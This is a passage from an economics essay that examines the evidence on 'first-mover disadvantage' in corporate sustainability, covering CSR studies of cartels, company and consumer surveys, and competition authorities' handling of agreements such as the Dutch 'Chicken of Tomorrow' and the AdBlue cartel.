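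Cartels raise prices by about 20% on average, so these firms probably had more money to spend on good causes. Yet their CSR showed no statistically significant change while they colluded. This is some evidence against the idea that competition leaves firms too poor to be responsible. It also doesn't support the prediction, from Schinkel and Spiegel's model, that firms which restrict output will compete harder on sustainability. But it is a weak test of that prediction, because the model is about improvements that buyers will pay for, and Ferrés and Marcet left product characteristics out of their scores.

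After the cartels broke up, the firms' CSR strengths rose by an amount equal to about 75% of the average for the whole sample. The cartel firms had started from a higher level, so the rise was closer to half of their own average. The number of "concerns", the rating agency's term for harmful or controversial conduct, did not fall.

The timing suggests that public investigations, rather than renewed competition, led the firms to increase their CSR. Investigations began about a year after the average cartel ended, and the increase came once an investigation became public. The largest member of each cartel, which had the most to lose from a scandal, increased its CSR more than the other members. Ferrés and Marcet interpret the increase as an attempt to repair the firms' reputations.

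Competition may still have contributed, since the rise in CSR strengths was three times as large among firms under stronger competitive pressure. A damaged reputation probably hurts a firm more when its customers can easily switch to a competitor. Consistent with this, firms with more CSR strengths kept more of their sales after the break-up.

The finding of no change during collusion is more useful, but a change may have been too small to detect, and a large company may have fixed prices in only one part of its business. Secret cartels also can't advertise what they are doing for the public, whereas members of an approved agreement can, and they have to show benefits to get approval.

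### What a CSR score measures

Three of these studies rely on CSR ratings, which combine very different measures. Ding and colleagues use scores that group roughly 130 indicators into three parts: the environment, the treatment of people, and CSR strategy. The strategy part has only eight indicators, including whether the firm has a CSR committee and publishes a CSR report, but it counts for a third of the average score, so a firm can improve its score noticeably without reducing any harm.

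Those scores are also based on rankings, so the average would stay near 50 even if every manufacturer in the world halved its emissions. Researchers can use the scores to tell whether firms facing stricter laws improved relative to others, but not how much those firms reduced pollution. They also could not use them to detect the effect of an agreement that made all the rated firms improve equally.

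Flammer counted the strengths in KLD's ratings and ignored the concerns, because earlier research had found that the two do not measure the same thing well enough to subtract one from the other. This is reasonable, but it means a company's score can rise when it adds a childcare scheme, even if it pollutes as much as before. The cartel firms show the problem, since they had about twice as many strengths as similar firms outside the cartels but also considerably more concerns. They were larger, so raters may have paid them more attention.

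Firms under competitive pressure may also advertise their good works more, which could influence the raters. Flammer's result held after accounting for advertising spending, but firms can publicise CSR in other ways. The studies of emissions, injuries and test results are less exposed to these problems. Their findings on the effect of competition also conflict, so bad measurement cannot fully explain the mixed results.

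### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the studies is probably what customers want. Competition gives customers more power to reward firms for supplying what they value. That may be a safer product or a cleaner car, but it may also be a pass certificate for a car with a faulty exhaust. Chen and co-authors found that misconduct hurt a firm's later sales only when the firm faced competitive pressure. In New York, however, inspection stations lost customers by following the rules.

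The effect of competition also depends on how firms can compete. A manufacturer facing cheap imports can offer something different, but a New York station sold a standard test at a fixed price and had few legal ways to stand out. Thanassoulis (2022) similarly concludes from theory that markets with many small competitors are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

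The evidence is thinnest for the case where first-mover disadvantage is supposed to arise, in which customers don't care whether firms follow the responsible practice or evade it, and buy whatever is cheapest. The car model predicts that competition will make no difference, because firms do nothing either way, while Shleifer's argument predicts that it will make conduct worse. Flammer found no change in CSR for society at large, which fits the car model slightly better, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

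An industry in deadlock would also be hard to detect with these methods. If no firm has adopted a costly practice, more competition cannot reduce its use, and the data will show no effect. That result could mean that competition is harmless, or that even a little competition stopped every firm from adopting the practice.

### The agreement nobody has observed

An exempted agreement would typically leave firms competing on price while they stopped competing on one responsible practice. The price-fixing cartels did almost the reverse. They suppressed competition on price and, as far as we know, left each member to decide on its own CSR. Tariff cuts and stricter laws change the pressure on firms in every respect at once. So even with a perfect estimate of how competition affects CSR, an authority would not know what a particular sustainability agreement would achieve.

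Exempted agreements are also too few, and too different from one another, for a study like Flammer's. Researchers would need many agreements with a measured outcome, such as tonnes of emissions, and similar industries without an agreement for comparison. They would also have to account for firms choosing whether to apply. Companies that were about to clean up anyway may be the most willing to sign, which would make agreements look more effective than they are.

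Even then, an average across industries might be of limited use to an authority deciding a single application. The existing studies offer little reason to assume that competition usually makes companies less responsible, so applicants who say it does in their industry should be able to explain what their customers want and why nobody can profit by supplying it.

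## Surveys of companies and consumers

Researchers and lobbyists have surveyed managers about why they hold back and customers about what they would pay, because statistics on tariffs and CSR scores cannot show either. Most of the company surveys come from organisations that want competition law clarified or loosened. The consumer surveys mostly involve hypothetical payments.

### Two complaints in one answer

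Managers tend to give two reasons for not adopting a costly practice. One is that customers would leave if the firm acted alone, which is first-mover disadvantage. The other is that acting with rivals might break competition law. Fear of the law is not evidence of first-mover disadvantage, because a company can worry about the legality of sharing lorries with a competitor even when sharing would save it money from the first day.

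*CMA call for inputs on environmental sustainability* (2021), by the law firm Linklaters and the economics consultancy Oxera, reports that 57% of respondents had not pursued sustainability projects because the legal risk was too high. It adds that this was partly due to concerns about first-mover disadvantage, but that conflates two complaints. Such concerns could explain why a firm wanted partners, but not why it thought the legal risk was too high.

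Their examples are also mixed. They attributed slow progress on carbon capture to a first-mover disadvantage, but the difficulty they described was that projects must be large to be economical. Their other main example concerns only the law. The members of the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative chose a non-binding common target for methane because many of them believed that a binding one could be illegal. Some members cited the European Commission's case against German car manufacturers, which ended in fines of €875 million for restricting competition in cleaning diesel emissions.

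### What companies told Linklaters

The 57% seems to come from a survey that Linklaters commissioned in 2020. According to Scottish Legal News' *Businesses call for changes to competition rules to boost collaboration*, the survey covered 200 sustainability leaders in five countries. It found that 36% of the leaders wanted an exemption from competition rules for sustainability, and another 32% wanted explicit guidance on what was lawful.

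Linklaters repeated the survey in summer 2023. Its *Competition Law remains a barrier to sustainability collaborations* describes a sample of 502 sustainability professionals, from middle managers to business owners, in the UK, the US, Germany, France and the Netherlands. Sustainable Brands, a trade publication, compared some of the answers with those from 2020.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 200 | 502 |
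| Wanted to work with peers, or thought it important | 93% | 82% |
| Competition law played a role in dropping a project | 48% | 60% |
| Dropped a project because the legal risk was too high | 57% | 56% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. One figure rose by 12 points while the other hardly moved, and in 2020 more people had dropped a project over legal risk than said competition law had played any role in dropping one. Perhaps some were thinking of other kinds of law. Linklaters' news release reports that fear of competition rules and litigation put off 60% of respondents, but Linklaters' *Competition law and sustainability collaborations* gives 57%. It seems safe to say that roughly half or more of the respondents had seen legal worries stop a project, but not that the problem grew.

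Neither row measures the fear of losing customers. The closest result, which Sustainable Brands describes without a figure, is that customers are unwilling to bear the cost of sustainability measures unless the whole industry adopts them. This is the managers' view of their customers. It could mean that customers are happier to pay when everyone else pays too, or that they pay because the cheaper product is no longer available. Only the first explanation would help an agreement pass the fair-share test.

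Some companies were cooperating despite fear of the law. In 2023, 34% of respondents had pooled logistics with others, 33% were developing greener packaging together, and 30% were working on minimum standards for their sector. Minimum standards are the kind of agreement that firms afraid of being undercut would want.

The answers may not closely reflect the actual legal risk. Responsible Investor's *US antitrust chilling effect yet to spread to corporates, survey suggests* reports that American companies were no more likely than European ones to back out, although American authorities had published no guidance and companies there faced threats of climate-related antitrust lawsuits. Linklaters' *I’m dreaming of a green 2024* reports that a large majority felt more confident about cooperating where authorities had issued guidance. But over a third of respondents did not know about the EU and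 UK guidance, and the survey closed three months before the CMA published its final version, so some of that confidence must have come from the idea of guidance rather than from reading it.

### Fear of acting alone

The Fairtrade Foundation, which certifies and promotes Fairtrade goods in the UK, asked about both complaints in a study of the British grocery sector, released before a meeting with the industry in January 2019. It reported that businesses were almost unanimous in seeing competition law as a barrier to collective action on low wages and low prices for farmers. It argued that they needed collective action because first-mover disadvantage made them afraid to act alone. This account at least separates the two complaints, since it uses first-mover disadvantage to explain why the grocers wanted to cooperate and competition law to explain why they had not done so.

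The grocers' fears about competition law turned out to be partly mistaken. Fairtrade later asked the CMA about a scheme in which grocery retailers would commit to buying additional Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa on long-term contracts. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CMA thought the scheme unlikely to raise competition concerns. Some of the fears may still have been justified, because a commitment to buy more Fairtrade goods is milder than an agreement to pay all farmers more.

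Other surveys show that financial concerns limit companies' sustainability efforts, which is not enough to establish first-mover disadvantage. Inquirer Business' *Rising costs force UK firms to compromise on sustainability* reports a 2023 survey of more than 500 British business leaders, in which almost three quarters said they had been forced to compromise on sustainability. The main reason, cited by 61%, was higher energy prices and other rising costs. An agreement with competitors would not make energy cheaper. PwC's *UK Investor Survey 2023* (2023) reports that 56% of British chief executives said concerns about lower returns inhibited their climate efforts to some extent. This result is as consistent with companies having no motive to agree as it is with first-mover disadvantage, because the executives did not say what they would expect to earn if their rivals acted too.

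The In House Lawyers Competition Law Association told the CMA that many businesses go as far as they can alone before seeking wider change in their industry. If so, the usual claim should be that firms stop too early, rather than that none starts.

### Whether to believe the answers

Schinkel (2020), in *Sustainable Development and Competition Law*, dismissed this kind of evidence. He called it naive to expect cartel members to consider harm to outsiders, even if they say in questionnaires that they will, because such answers are "self-serving". A company that blames competition law for its inaction looks better than one that admits it did not want to spend the money, and it may gain some freedom to cooperate. Linklaters, the firm asking the questions, also had an interest, since its *Competition and Sustainability Series* offered the 2020 results alongside advice for clients on how to cooperate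 lawfully.

The objection is a good reason to give the answers less weight, but probably not to ignore them. The people surveyed were sustainability staff, who presumably want their companies to do more and would gain little personally from a cartel. They could still be wrong about why their company dropped a project, especially if their superiors used the law as an excuse. The requests for guidance (32%) are also harder to dismiss than the requests for an exemption (36%), because clearer rules can expose bad agreements as easily as they protect good ones.

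Business representatives have also said things that weaken their own case. The International Chamber of Commerce's *When chilling contributes to warming* (2022) concedes that companies' fear of competition law is often unfounded. Linklaters and Oxera say some companies gave up beneficial projects over perceived risks "despite our advice". Both admissions suggest the fear is sincere, but they are a weak argument for changing the law.

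Like Schinkel, some competition authorities are sceptical. They doubt that the problem is serious because firms bring them so few cases. The ICC replied that firms abandon projects before approaching an authority, because reviews in several countries are slow, expensive and unpredictable, and because nobody wants to pay for the test case. It presented 12 examples of companies that wanted to cooperate on climate change. The ICC is a business organisation and chose the examples itself, so they can show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The in-house lawyers add that colleagues may drop an idea before any lawyer hears of it, in which case an authority's files would contain little evidence of the problem.

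### How to measure willingness to pay

Whether a firm would lose customers depends on their willingness to pay, which economists can estimate in several ways. The simplest is to ask people how much extra they would pay for the cleaner product. Linklaters and Oxera warn that the answers can suffer from social bias, when people want to look good, and strategic bias, when they try to influence the outcome. For instance, people who want the product to be sold may name a high figure because they know nobody will hold them to it.

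A choice experiment, also known as conjoint analysis, makes both biases harder to act on. The researcher shows people several versions of a product that differ in price and other features, and asks which they would buy. In the simplest version, the appeal of each option is

*U* = *bG* − *aP*,

where *P* is the price and *G* is 1 if the product is clean and 0 if it is not. The researcher estimates *a* and *b* from many choices, and willingness to pay is *b*/*a*. If making a product clean wins over as many people as cutting its price by 30 cents, the clean version is worth 30 cents to them. People find it harder to exaggerate when they don't state a figure and have several features to consider at once. But the choices are still usually hypothetical.

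Real purchases avoid that problem because customers spend money. But a cleaner product may also taste better or have a better-known brand, so the price difference may reflect more than the value customers place on cleaner production. Nobody can observe purchases of a product that no firm has launched, either. An experiment with real payments can deal with some of these problems, as the Amsterdam laboratory markets did.

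People generally say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. Its size varies with the product and the wording of the question, so an authority cannot correct every survey by subtracting the same percentage. Tight budgets widen the gap between what people want to buy and what they do buy. BusinessGreen reported that most of the 2,000 British adults Deloitte surveyed in 2023 blamed the cost of living for not switching to greener behaviour.

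An authority also has to decide how well informed the surveyed buyers should be. Oxera describes a proposal by Roman Inderst and Stefan Thomas to measure "reflective" willingness to pay, which is what people would pay after receiving more information and time to think. It is often higher than ordinary willingness to pay. Firms seeking an exemption could cite the low ordinary figure to show that going first would lose them customers, and the high reflective figure to show that buyers get a fair share of the benefits. Both claims can be true if shoppers are badly informed, but the authority should then ask whether informing them would make the exemption unnecessary.

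### People who would pay if others did

The largest survey on paying for climate action covered 129,902 people in 125 countries, as part of the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022. Interviewers asked whether people would give up 1% of their household's income each month to help limit global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, 6% would give a smaller share, and 26% would give nothing. Support was lower in the richest fifth of countries (62%) than in the poorest fifth (78%).

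In a separate American sample used to check the survey question against behaviour, people who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than the others did. The answers therefore help to identify who cares more. But 43% is a modest difference between groups that supposedly disagree about giving up 1% of their income every month, and it does not show that those who said yes would pay that much.

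Interviewers then asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would agree to contribute 1%. The average guess was 43, which is 26 points below the actual share, and the average was too low in every country. People who guessed higher were also more likely to say yes themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each additional point in the guess. This is consistent with conditional cooperation, in which people contribute if they think others will.

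If the link were causal, correcting the whole error would raise willingness by about 12 points. That is probably too high. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so their own willingness may be what raises their guesses about others.

*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that correcting people's beliefs about what others think has little effect. The 3,653 participants in its experiment, from 11 countries, underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believed that humans contribute to climate change. Telling some of them the true figures had almost no effect on their willingness to change how they lived or on their support for government action. It may have made them very slightly more willing to express their views. Earlier experiments had found larger effects, but many of them used invented figures for the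 consensus. The experiment did not correct beliefs about other people's willingness to pay, which may matter more to a conditional cooperator.

They also note that people generally underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. This could explain part of the 26-point gap, but not all of it, because a tendency to guess towards the middle would not take the average guess from 69% to below 50%. People may also have been guessing how many others would actually pay. If many of the 69% would not keep their word, 43% might be the better estimate of that number.

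Conditional willingness to pay matters for first-mover disadvantage because buyers may pay more for a clean product once others have switched, as in the model by Inderst and colleagues. Suppose a clean product costs €1 more, and each buyer would pay 60 cents extra if nobody else bought it and €1.10 extra if everyone did. An ordinary survey about each person's own purchase, with no mention of what others buy, would measure only the 60 cents and miss the €1.10 that could justify a joint switch.

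The global survey makes such buyers more plausible, but it does not show that they exist in any particular market. It asked about contributing part of one's income, not about paying a higher price for chicken or steel. It also asked about voluntary contributions, whereas an agreement to withdraw the dirty product would also raise prices for the 26% who would give nothing. Although 89% of respondents wanted their government to do more, this supports regulation more directly than agreements between companies, which none of the questions mentioned.

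If buyers underestimate one another, managers may underestimate buyers too. A firm might then be wrong to expect a loss from going first, and it could find out more cheaply by running a trial in a few shops than by making an agreement with its rivals.

### Better questions

The company surveys could have revealed much more by asking managers what they would expect to earn if every rival switched, and whether they would support a law requiring the switch. They could also have asked managers who had tried to go first what happened to their sales, and an authority could check the answers against the companies' accounts.

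The most useful consumer survey would vary how many other people switch while keeping the product and its price the same. A trial with real purchases could then check the answers about a single clean product, but not the answers about a switch by the whole market.

Even honest, well-informed managers could not say how strict an agreement would be, because that depends on bargaining that happens only when competitors write one.

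## The record of real agreements

Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets made such an agreement, the "Chicken of Tomorrow", in February 2013. The supermarkets argued that none of them could switch to better chicken alone. The ACM, the Dutch competition authority, advised against the agreement in January 2015. Five years later, the ACM checked what the supermarkets were selling without the agreement, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of first-mover disadvantage.

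### What the chicken industry agreed

Ordinary chickens sold in Dutch supermarkets lived for about 40 days and grew so fast that more than half had moderate or severe trouble walking. In June 2014 they still made up 58% to 95% of the chicken on sale in the supermarkets that the campaign group Wakker Dier inspected, according to NL Times' *Stores still selling factory farm chicken* (2014).

The agreement would have removed these birds from supermarkets by 2020. According to the ACM, supermarkets would buy only slower-growing chickens that gained at most 50 grams a day. Farmers would keep 19 birds per square metre instead of 21, give them more straw and six hours of unbroken darkness, and cut antibiotic use and emissions of ammonia and fine dust. These were minimum standards, so any supermarket could still sell chicken raised to higher ones. The agreement did not cover prices. The supermarkets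 taking part sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought. Exports, roughly 70% of Dutch production, were exempt.

### How the authority reached its refusal

The ACM's economists wanted to know whether shoppers would gain more from the Chicken of Tomorrow than they paid for it. For *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'* (2014), Mulder, Zomer and colleagues ran the survey that Inderst and colleagues later used as evidence of social norms. Each participant made 15 choices between two kinds of chicken. The answers implied that people would pay 2.3 cents more per half-kilo of fillet for each extra day of a chicken's life, and 11.2 cents more for each bird fewer per square metre. The Chicken of Tomorrow would live five days longer, with two fewer birds per square metre, so it was worth 34 cents more per half-kilo to them, or 68 cents more per kilo.

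Lower emissions added 14 cents. The economists counted no benefit from using fewer antibiotics, because farmers had already cut their use below the agreement's target. The total benefit was 82 cents per kilo of fillet and the extra cost was €1.46, so buyers would lose 64 cents. Other ways of analysing the answers gave losses between 40 cents and €1.07.

The cost estimate is more open to criticism than the survey. The economists assigned the whole extra cost, about 22 cents per kilo of live chicken, to the fillet, which is only 16% of a chicken's weight. Peter van Horne, the poultry economist who made the original calculation, objected at a hearing in the Dutch parliament. According to Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*, he said that the €1.46 was a cost to supermarkets, which they might not pass on in full, and that it should be spread over several products.

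His second point changes the result considerably. Fillet made up about 58% of the fresh chicken that supermarkets sold in 2014, by weight. If we spread the cost and the environmental benefit over all of that chicken, the cost falls to 84 cents per kilo and the total benefit to 76 cents, so the loss shrinks from 64 cents to about 8. This assumes that shoppers care as much about how a chicken lived when they buy its legs as when they buy fillet, which they may not. But the agreement was probably much closer to passing the fair-share test than the published figures suggest.

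The ACM also rejected the supermarkets' claim of a first-mover disadvantage, though it said it had not analysed in depth whether the agreement was necessary. It pointed out that supermarkets already competed on animal welfare. Some sold chicken with one star from the Better Life label, run by the animal protection society Dierenbescherming, which required more space and a covered outdoor area. Judging by the survey, shoppers would pay almost €12 more per kilo for one-star fillet, but shops charged only about €3 more. The ACM concluded that supermarkets were failing to explain the product to customers and could do well by selling it.

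A simpler explanation is that the €12 figure is wrong. If shoppers valued one-star chicken at four times its extra price, it should have sold far better than it did. The economists had also asked people directly for the most they would pay, and these answers implied a premium of only about €1.70 per kilo for one star, which is below the price difference in the shops and fits the low sales much better. So the ACM used one of the least believable numbers in the survey to show that supermarkets could act alone.

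However, the same survey also contained evidence of a first-mover disadvantage, which the ACM's legal analysis did not mention. People would pay about €1.50 more per kilo for a type of chicken that many others bought. This gave ordinary chicken an advantage over a new kind sold by one small chain. Taken literally, the figures mean that shoppers would have valued the Chicken of Tomorrow at 82 cents per kilo less than ordinary chicken if hardly anyone else was buying it. That would be a severe disadvantage. A joint switch would have removed it, but buyers would still have paid more than the improvement was worth to them.

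*Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018) describes some critics' objection that a survey of willingness to pay cannot capture the value of an animal's life, because the animal counts only as far as shoppers will pay for it. Wakker Dier welcomed the refusal because it thought the improvements were too small, and at the hearing it called them greenwashing.

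### What the supermarkets did separately

Albert Heijn, the largest Dutch supermarket chain, introduced a new basic chicken in May 2014, eight months before the ACM published its analysis. Jumbo followed in October with a stricter standard, according to Poultry World's *Chicken of Tomorrow is here today* (2017). Both chains had already announced their changes when Marc Janssen of the supermarkets' trade association told the parliamentary hearing that a chain could not take this step alone because cheaper rivals would drive it out of the market.

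By early 2016 the two had stopped selling ordinary fresh chicken, and by July 2017 every chain had its own version of the new chicken. ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en ‘Kip van Morgen’* (2020) compares the agreement ACM had turned down with the versions sold by chains that held 97% of the market.

| | Birds per square metre | Days of life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chicken in 2013 | 21 | 40 |
| Chicken of Tomorrow (planned for 2020) | 19 | 45 |
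| Coop, Spar, Hoogvliet and Jan Linders, 2020 | 17 | 45 |
| Albert Heijn, 2020 | 15–16 | 49 |
| Jumbo, 2020 | 13.5 | 49 |
| One-star Better Life label | 12 | 56 |

Every chain's chickens had more space than the agreement required and, as far as the ACM could tell, lived at least as long as it required. A few details were uncertain, such as how many hours of darkness the birds got, and Wakker Dier disputed some of the supermarkets' figures. The share of fresh chicken with a Better Life or organic label rose from 11% in 2014 to 21% in 2018, then fell to 19.4%.

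The supermarkets then went further. In 2021 Albert Heijn, Jumbo, Lidl and Plus announced within weeks of one another that they would sell only chicken with at least one star by 2023, according to Pluimveeweb's *Meer concepten en minder reguliere kuikens*. The remaining chains made the same promise, some reluctantly. Schotman's *Aldi, Nettorama, Boni en Vomar nog niet volledig over op sterkip* reports that just before the deadline of 1 January 2024, Wakker Dier found that unlabelled chicken was still a considerable part of the range at four chains. Aldi expected to be only a few weeks late.

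The usual claim was therefore wrong in these shops. One firm went first, its rivals followed, and none of them went back to the old chicken. In the payoff tables, this looks like a coordination game, or an industry with no first-mover disadvantage, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### What shoppers paid

The ACM concluded that consumers were willing to pay more than the price rise expected from the Chicken of Tomorrow, provided that the improvement was larger. Its price data support this less well than the ACM suggests. In 2014 one-star fillet cost €2.60 per kilo more than unlabelled fillet, or almost 40% more. In 2019 it cost €2.36 more, or 28%. These figures imply that the price of unlabelled fillet rose from roughly €6.50 to €8.40 per kilo. Some of that increase must reflect general inflation and other costs. But supermarkets had withdrawn the cheaper chicken, so shoppers who paid the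 increase were not choosing better welfare over a lower price.

Even so, supermarkets sold 13% more fresh chicken in 2019 than in 2014, which suggests that the industry could raise its standards without losing many customers.

The ACM had objected that shoppers would lose the choice of ordinary chicken and pay more. Both happened anyway, and sooner than the agreement had planned. The refusal did not benefit shoppers who cared only about price, though it probably benefited the birds, assuming the agreement would have held supermarkets to its low standard.

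That assumption is doubtful. The agreement set only a minimum, and Albert Heijn and Jumbo announced their chickens while it was still in place. Jumbo designed its chicken to exceed that minimum. Theorists who expect agreements to weaken competition on quality would not have predicted this.

### Why the supermarkets moved

The timing also weakens the before-and-after test. When Albert Heijn switched, it had reason to expect its rivals to follow, because all the large chains had promised in 2013 to switch by 2020. The agreement may have given Albert Heijn the assurance that a first mover needs in a coordination game. The ACM acknowledged in 2020 that the companies might have kept to the spirit of the agreement despite the refusal, or used it as a focal point (a target that each expected the others to aim for). It could not estimate what would have happened if it had allowed the agreement.

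Campaigners were the other big influence. Wakker Dier publicly shamed supermarkets that promoted cheap chicken and praised those that switched. ACM's *Verkoopstrategieën van Nederlandse supermarkten* (2022) reports in a footnote that pressure groups had often driven supermarkets' sustainability efforts, and that customer demand mattered less. Such campaigns change supermarkets' incentives, because a chain that went first escaped the bad publicity and each one that followed left the rest more exposed. In 2021 Wakker Dier placed newspaper advertisements praising the chains that had promised to switch to one-star chicken, and its spokeswoman named the four that had not.

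Dutch farmers raised chickens for export and for restaurants under the same laws as chickens for supermarkets. In 2020 the export and restaurant birds, about 65–70% of the total, still came from ordinary fast-growing breeds. Campaigners could not easily reach this market, and without a well-known Dutch brand to embarrass, it did not change. The supermarket results are therefore weak evidence that an industry selling to anonymous buyers would change.

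Supermarkets also had commercial reasons to switch. Slower-growing birds have fewer meat defects, such as wooden breast, and need few or no antibiotics. These benefits go to the firm that switches, so they make it easier to go first.

The star label served some of the purposes of an agreement. It gave every chain the same definition of better chicken, and Dierenbescherming checked the farms, so shoppers did not have to trust the supermarket. Dierenbescherming argued that a shared standard prevents unfair competition on price, according to Pluimveeweb's *Weer acht supermarkten stappen over op sterrenvlees*. The industry had a similar argument for an agreement, but with the label an outside body set the standard and each chain decided separately whether to adopt it. Wakker Dier then checked whether the chains kept their promises, which firms in a cartel would have had to do themselves.

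Going second also seems to have had a disadvantage. In interviews for the ACM's 2022 study, supermarkets said they were less likely to raise the price of an improved product if a competitor already sold something similar. Albert Heijn said it absorbed the extra cost of its own programme. Similarly, in the Amsterdam laboratory markets, sellers of the fair good lost their premium when a rival copied them.

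Some people doubted that the result was good. One-star chickens live at least a week longer than the supermarkets' own versions they replaced, so they eat more and produce more manure. The finance director of Boni, the last chain to promise the switch, said this was bad for the climate (DutchNews.nl, *Supermarkets to sell ‘better life’ chicken only from end 2023*, 2021). The chairman of the poultry farmers' union agreed, and feared that supermarkets would break their word and buy from Poland after farmers had invested in new barns. Van Horne thought the extra welfare was small for its cost. Supermarkets had competed on the improvement that campaigners could most easily publicise, which was not necessarily the best one.

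The case is strong evidence that Dutch supermarkets did not need an exemption, but weaker evidence that they did not need to coordinate at all, because a published plan, a trusted label and a campaign group all pushed them in the same direction.

### Washing machines, coal plants and deodorants

Supporters of exemptions most often cite CECED, an agreement named after the trade association of European appliance makers. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine producers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It expected buyers to save more on electricity than they paid in higher prices. In 2021 ProMarket called this the only precedent for exempting such an agreement.

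CECED is a poor guide to most other cases because the buyers themselves benefited greatly, through lower electricity bills. Poultry farmers could not offer shoppers a similar saving. The CECED producers probably needed an agreement only because buyers overlooked the running costs, as in the Commission's later washing machine example.

In its other early refusal, the ACM rejected a 2013 plan by Dutch power companies to close five old coal plants together, as part of a national energy agreement. European power companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The Dutch companies would not give up the permits freed by the closures, so other companies could have used them. The plan would therefore have raised electricity prices without delivering the cut in carbon dioxide that the companies claimed.

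The Dutch government then closed the five plants by setting a legal minimum efficiency that they could not meet. The last one shut in 2017. In 2019 parliament banned the use of coal in power stations from 2030. Unlike the supermarkets, the power companies did not compete to do separately what the authority had stopped them from doing together. Households cannot tell which plant their electricity came from, and each plant was worth money to its owner for as long as it ran. The coal plants are a better example than the chickens of a practice that competition would not end, but the government ended it through regulation rather than by exempting the companies from competition law.

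A smaller example is Unilever's compressed deodorants, which pack the same number of doses into a smaller can and so save on packaging and transport. Unilever shared its patents with competitors, but the cans did not catch on. The company said this was because shoppers thought they were getting less.

In *Sustainability agreements and antitrust*, Schinkel asked how Procter & Gamble would benefit if Unilever reduced its emissions by offering smaller deodorant cans first. One reasonable answer is lower costs, since smaller cans should be cheaper to make and ship. If Unilever taught shoppers that a small can lasts as long as a large one, Procter & Gamble could sell small cans too without paying to teach shoppers itself. The Commission's guidelines describe almost the same kind of free-riding on consumer education. An agreement might also treat buyers fairly, since they would get the same amount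 of deodorant. But a joint advertising campaign would probably have addressed the misunderstanding just as well. Unilever's failure also does not show whether rivals held back because they feared going first or because they doubted that the product would sell.

In an older Dutch case, from 2001, several supermarket chains asked to add 10 cents to the price of a litre of milk without promising a better product. They wanted to cover higher purchasing costs after an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The competition authority refused, according to Bos and colleagues.

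### Agreements cleared since 2021

Authorities have since become more welcoming, and have informally cleared a number of agreements. Most of these reveal little about first-mover disadvantage.

In 2022 the ACM allowed Shell and TotalEnergies to work together on storing carbon dioxide in empty gas fields under the North Sea. The obstacle was the size of the investment and the need to attract enough customers to justify it, rather than a cheaper rival. That year the ACM also let soft-drink makers remove the plastic handles from their multipacks. A firm that did this alone could conceivably lose a few customers, but hardly enough to threaten its business. The ACM's 2024 and 2025 cases on coffee capsules, asphalt, textiles and metals also mostly concern recycling or cleaner processes.

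In early 2022, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, accepted a voluntary commitment by food retailers to work towards living wages for banana workers. The commitment did not fix prices. But the authority objected to a dairy-sector proposal for a surcharge to raise farmers' incomes, much as the Dutch authority had objected to the extra 10 cents on milk.

The British grocery scheme for Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa is more relevant, since grocers had said beforehand that they were afraid to act alone. But the CMA thought the scheme unlikely to harm competition, so nobody had to prove that the fear was justified. The same is true of the European port operators who wanted to buy electric container carriers together.

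Informal clearances are limited evidence of a first-mover disadvantage, because companies can mention one without having to measure it. No authority seems to have followed up these agreements with a study like the one of Dutch chicken, so we don't know how much more the companies did than they would have done anyway.

### Why so few companies have asked

A 2021 ProMarket article argued that if competition stopped companies from acting responsibly, many should have brought agreements to the authorities most in favour of them, yet those authorities could report hardly any. The business lobby's reply, again, is that companies give up before they reach the authority. The ACM's position on the Chicken of Tomorrow may have contributed to this. In 2020 the ACM noted that people still very often cited that position as an obstacle to private initiatives.

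The two explanations predict different responses to clearer and looser legal rules. Such rules should lead to ambitious proposals if companies were holding back mainly from legal fear, but should make little difference if companies had little wish to cooperate on anything costly.

The record so far partly supports both sides. The Netherlands has relaxed its approach the most, and its competition authority has reported a steady supply of cases, while the Commission waited almost three years for its first two. This suggests that fear of the law did matter. But the published cases are modest. Companies have asked to buy equipment together, store carbon and recycle capsules. Very few seem to have asked to replace a cheap, popular product with a more expensive one, which is the kind of case the first-mover disadvantage argument is mostly about.

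Fear of legal consequences could still explain part of that pattern, since a company will try its safest proposal first, and the Dutch authority cannot bind the Commission or the courts. But the authorities have offered informal advice for several years now. If many industries were in a deadlock that only an agreement could break, we would expect at least a few to have come forward with figures.

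### Cartels that held back cleaner products

Competitors have also cooperated on environmental matters without asking regulators first. The European Commission punished three such groups between 2011 and 2021, and their agreements are the best evidence for the worry about cartel greenwashing.

The clearest case is an agreement among the German car makers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group on the size of the AdBlue tanks in their diesel cars. AdBlue is a fluid that can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from exhaust, and a car with a larger tank can use more of it between refills. The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but avoided competing to do so. This is what Schinkel and Spiegel's model predicts when firms decide together how much to invest. Maurits Dolmans, who favours allowing more cooperation, conceded in a reply to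 Schinkel that this may have been greenwashing, with firms agreeing to go green only as far as they could pass on the cost.

Europe's truck makers coordinated their list prices for 14 years. They also coordinated when to introduce the technology needed for stricter emission standards, and how to pass its cost on to customers. The law set the standards, so the firms could not avoid them altogether, but by agreeing on timing they made sure that none of them would gain by introducing the technology early.

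The detergent cartel began with an environmental project. Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel were carrying out a trade association's plan to make washing powder more compact, which saves packaging and transport. While doing so, they agreed not to cut prices as the packages got smaller. In 2011 the Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million. It did not fine Henkel, because Henkel had reported the cartel. The powder did become more compact, so the environmental benefit was real. But the firms also used the meetings that the project required to protect their prices, and an authority that had approved the project would have had to watch for that.

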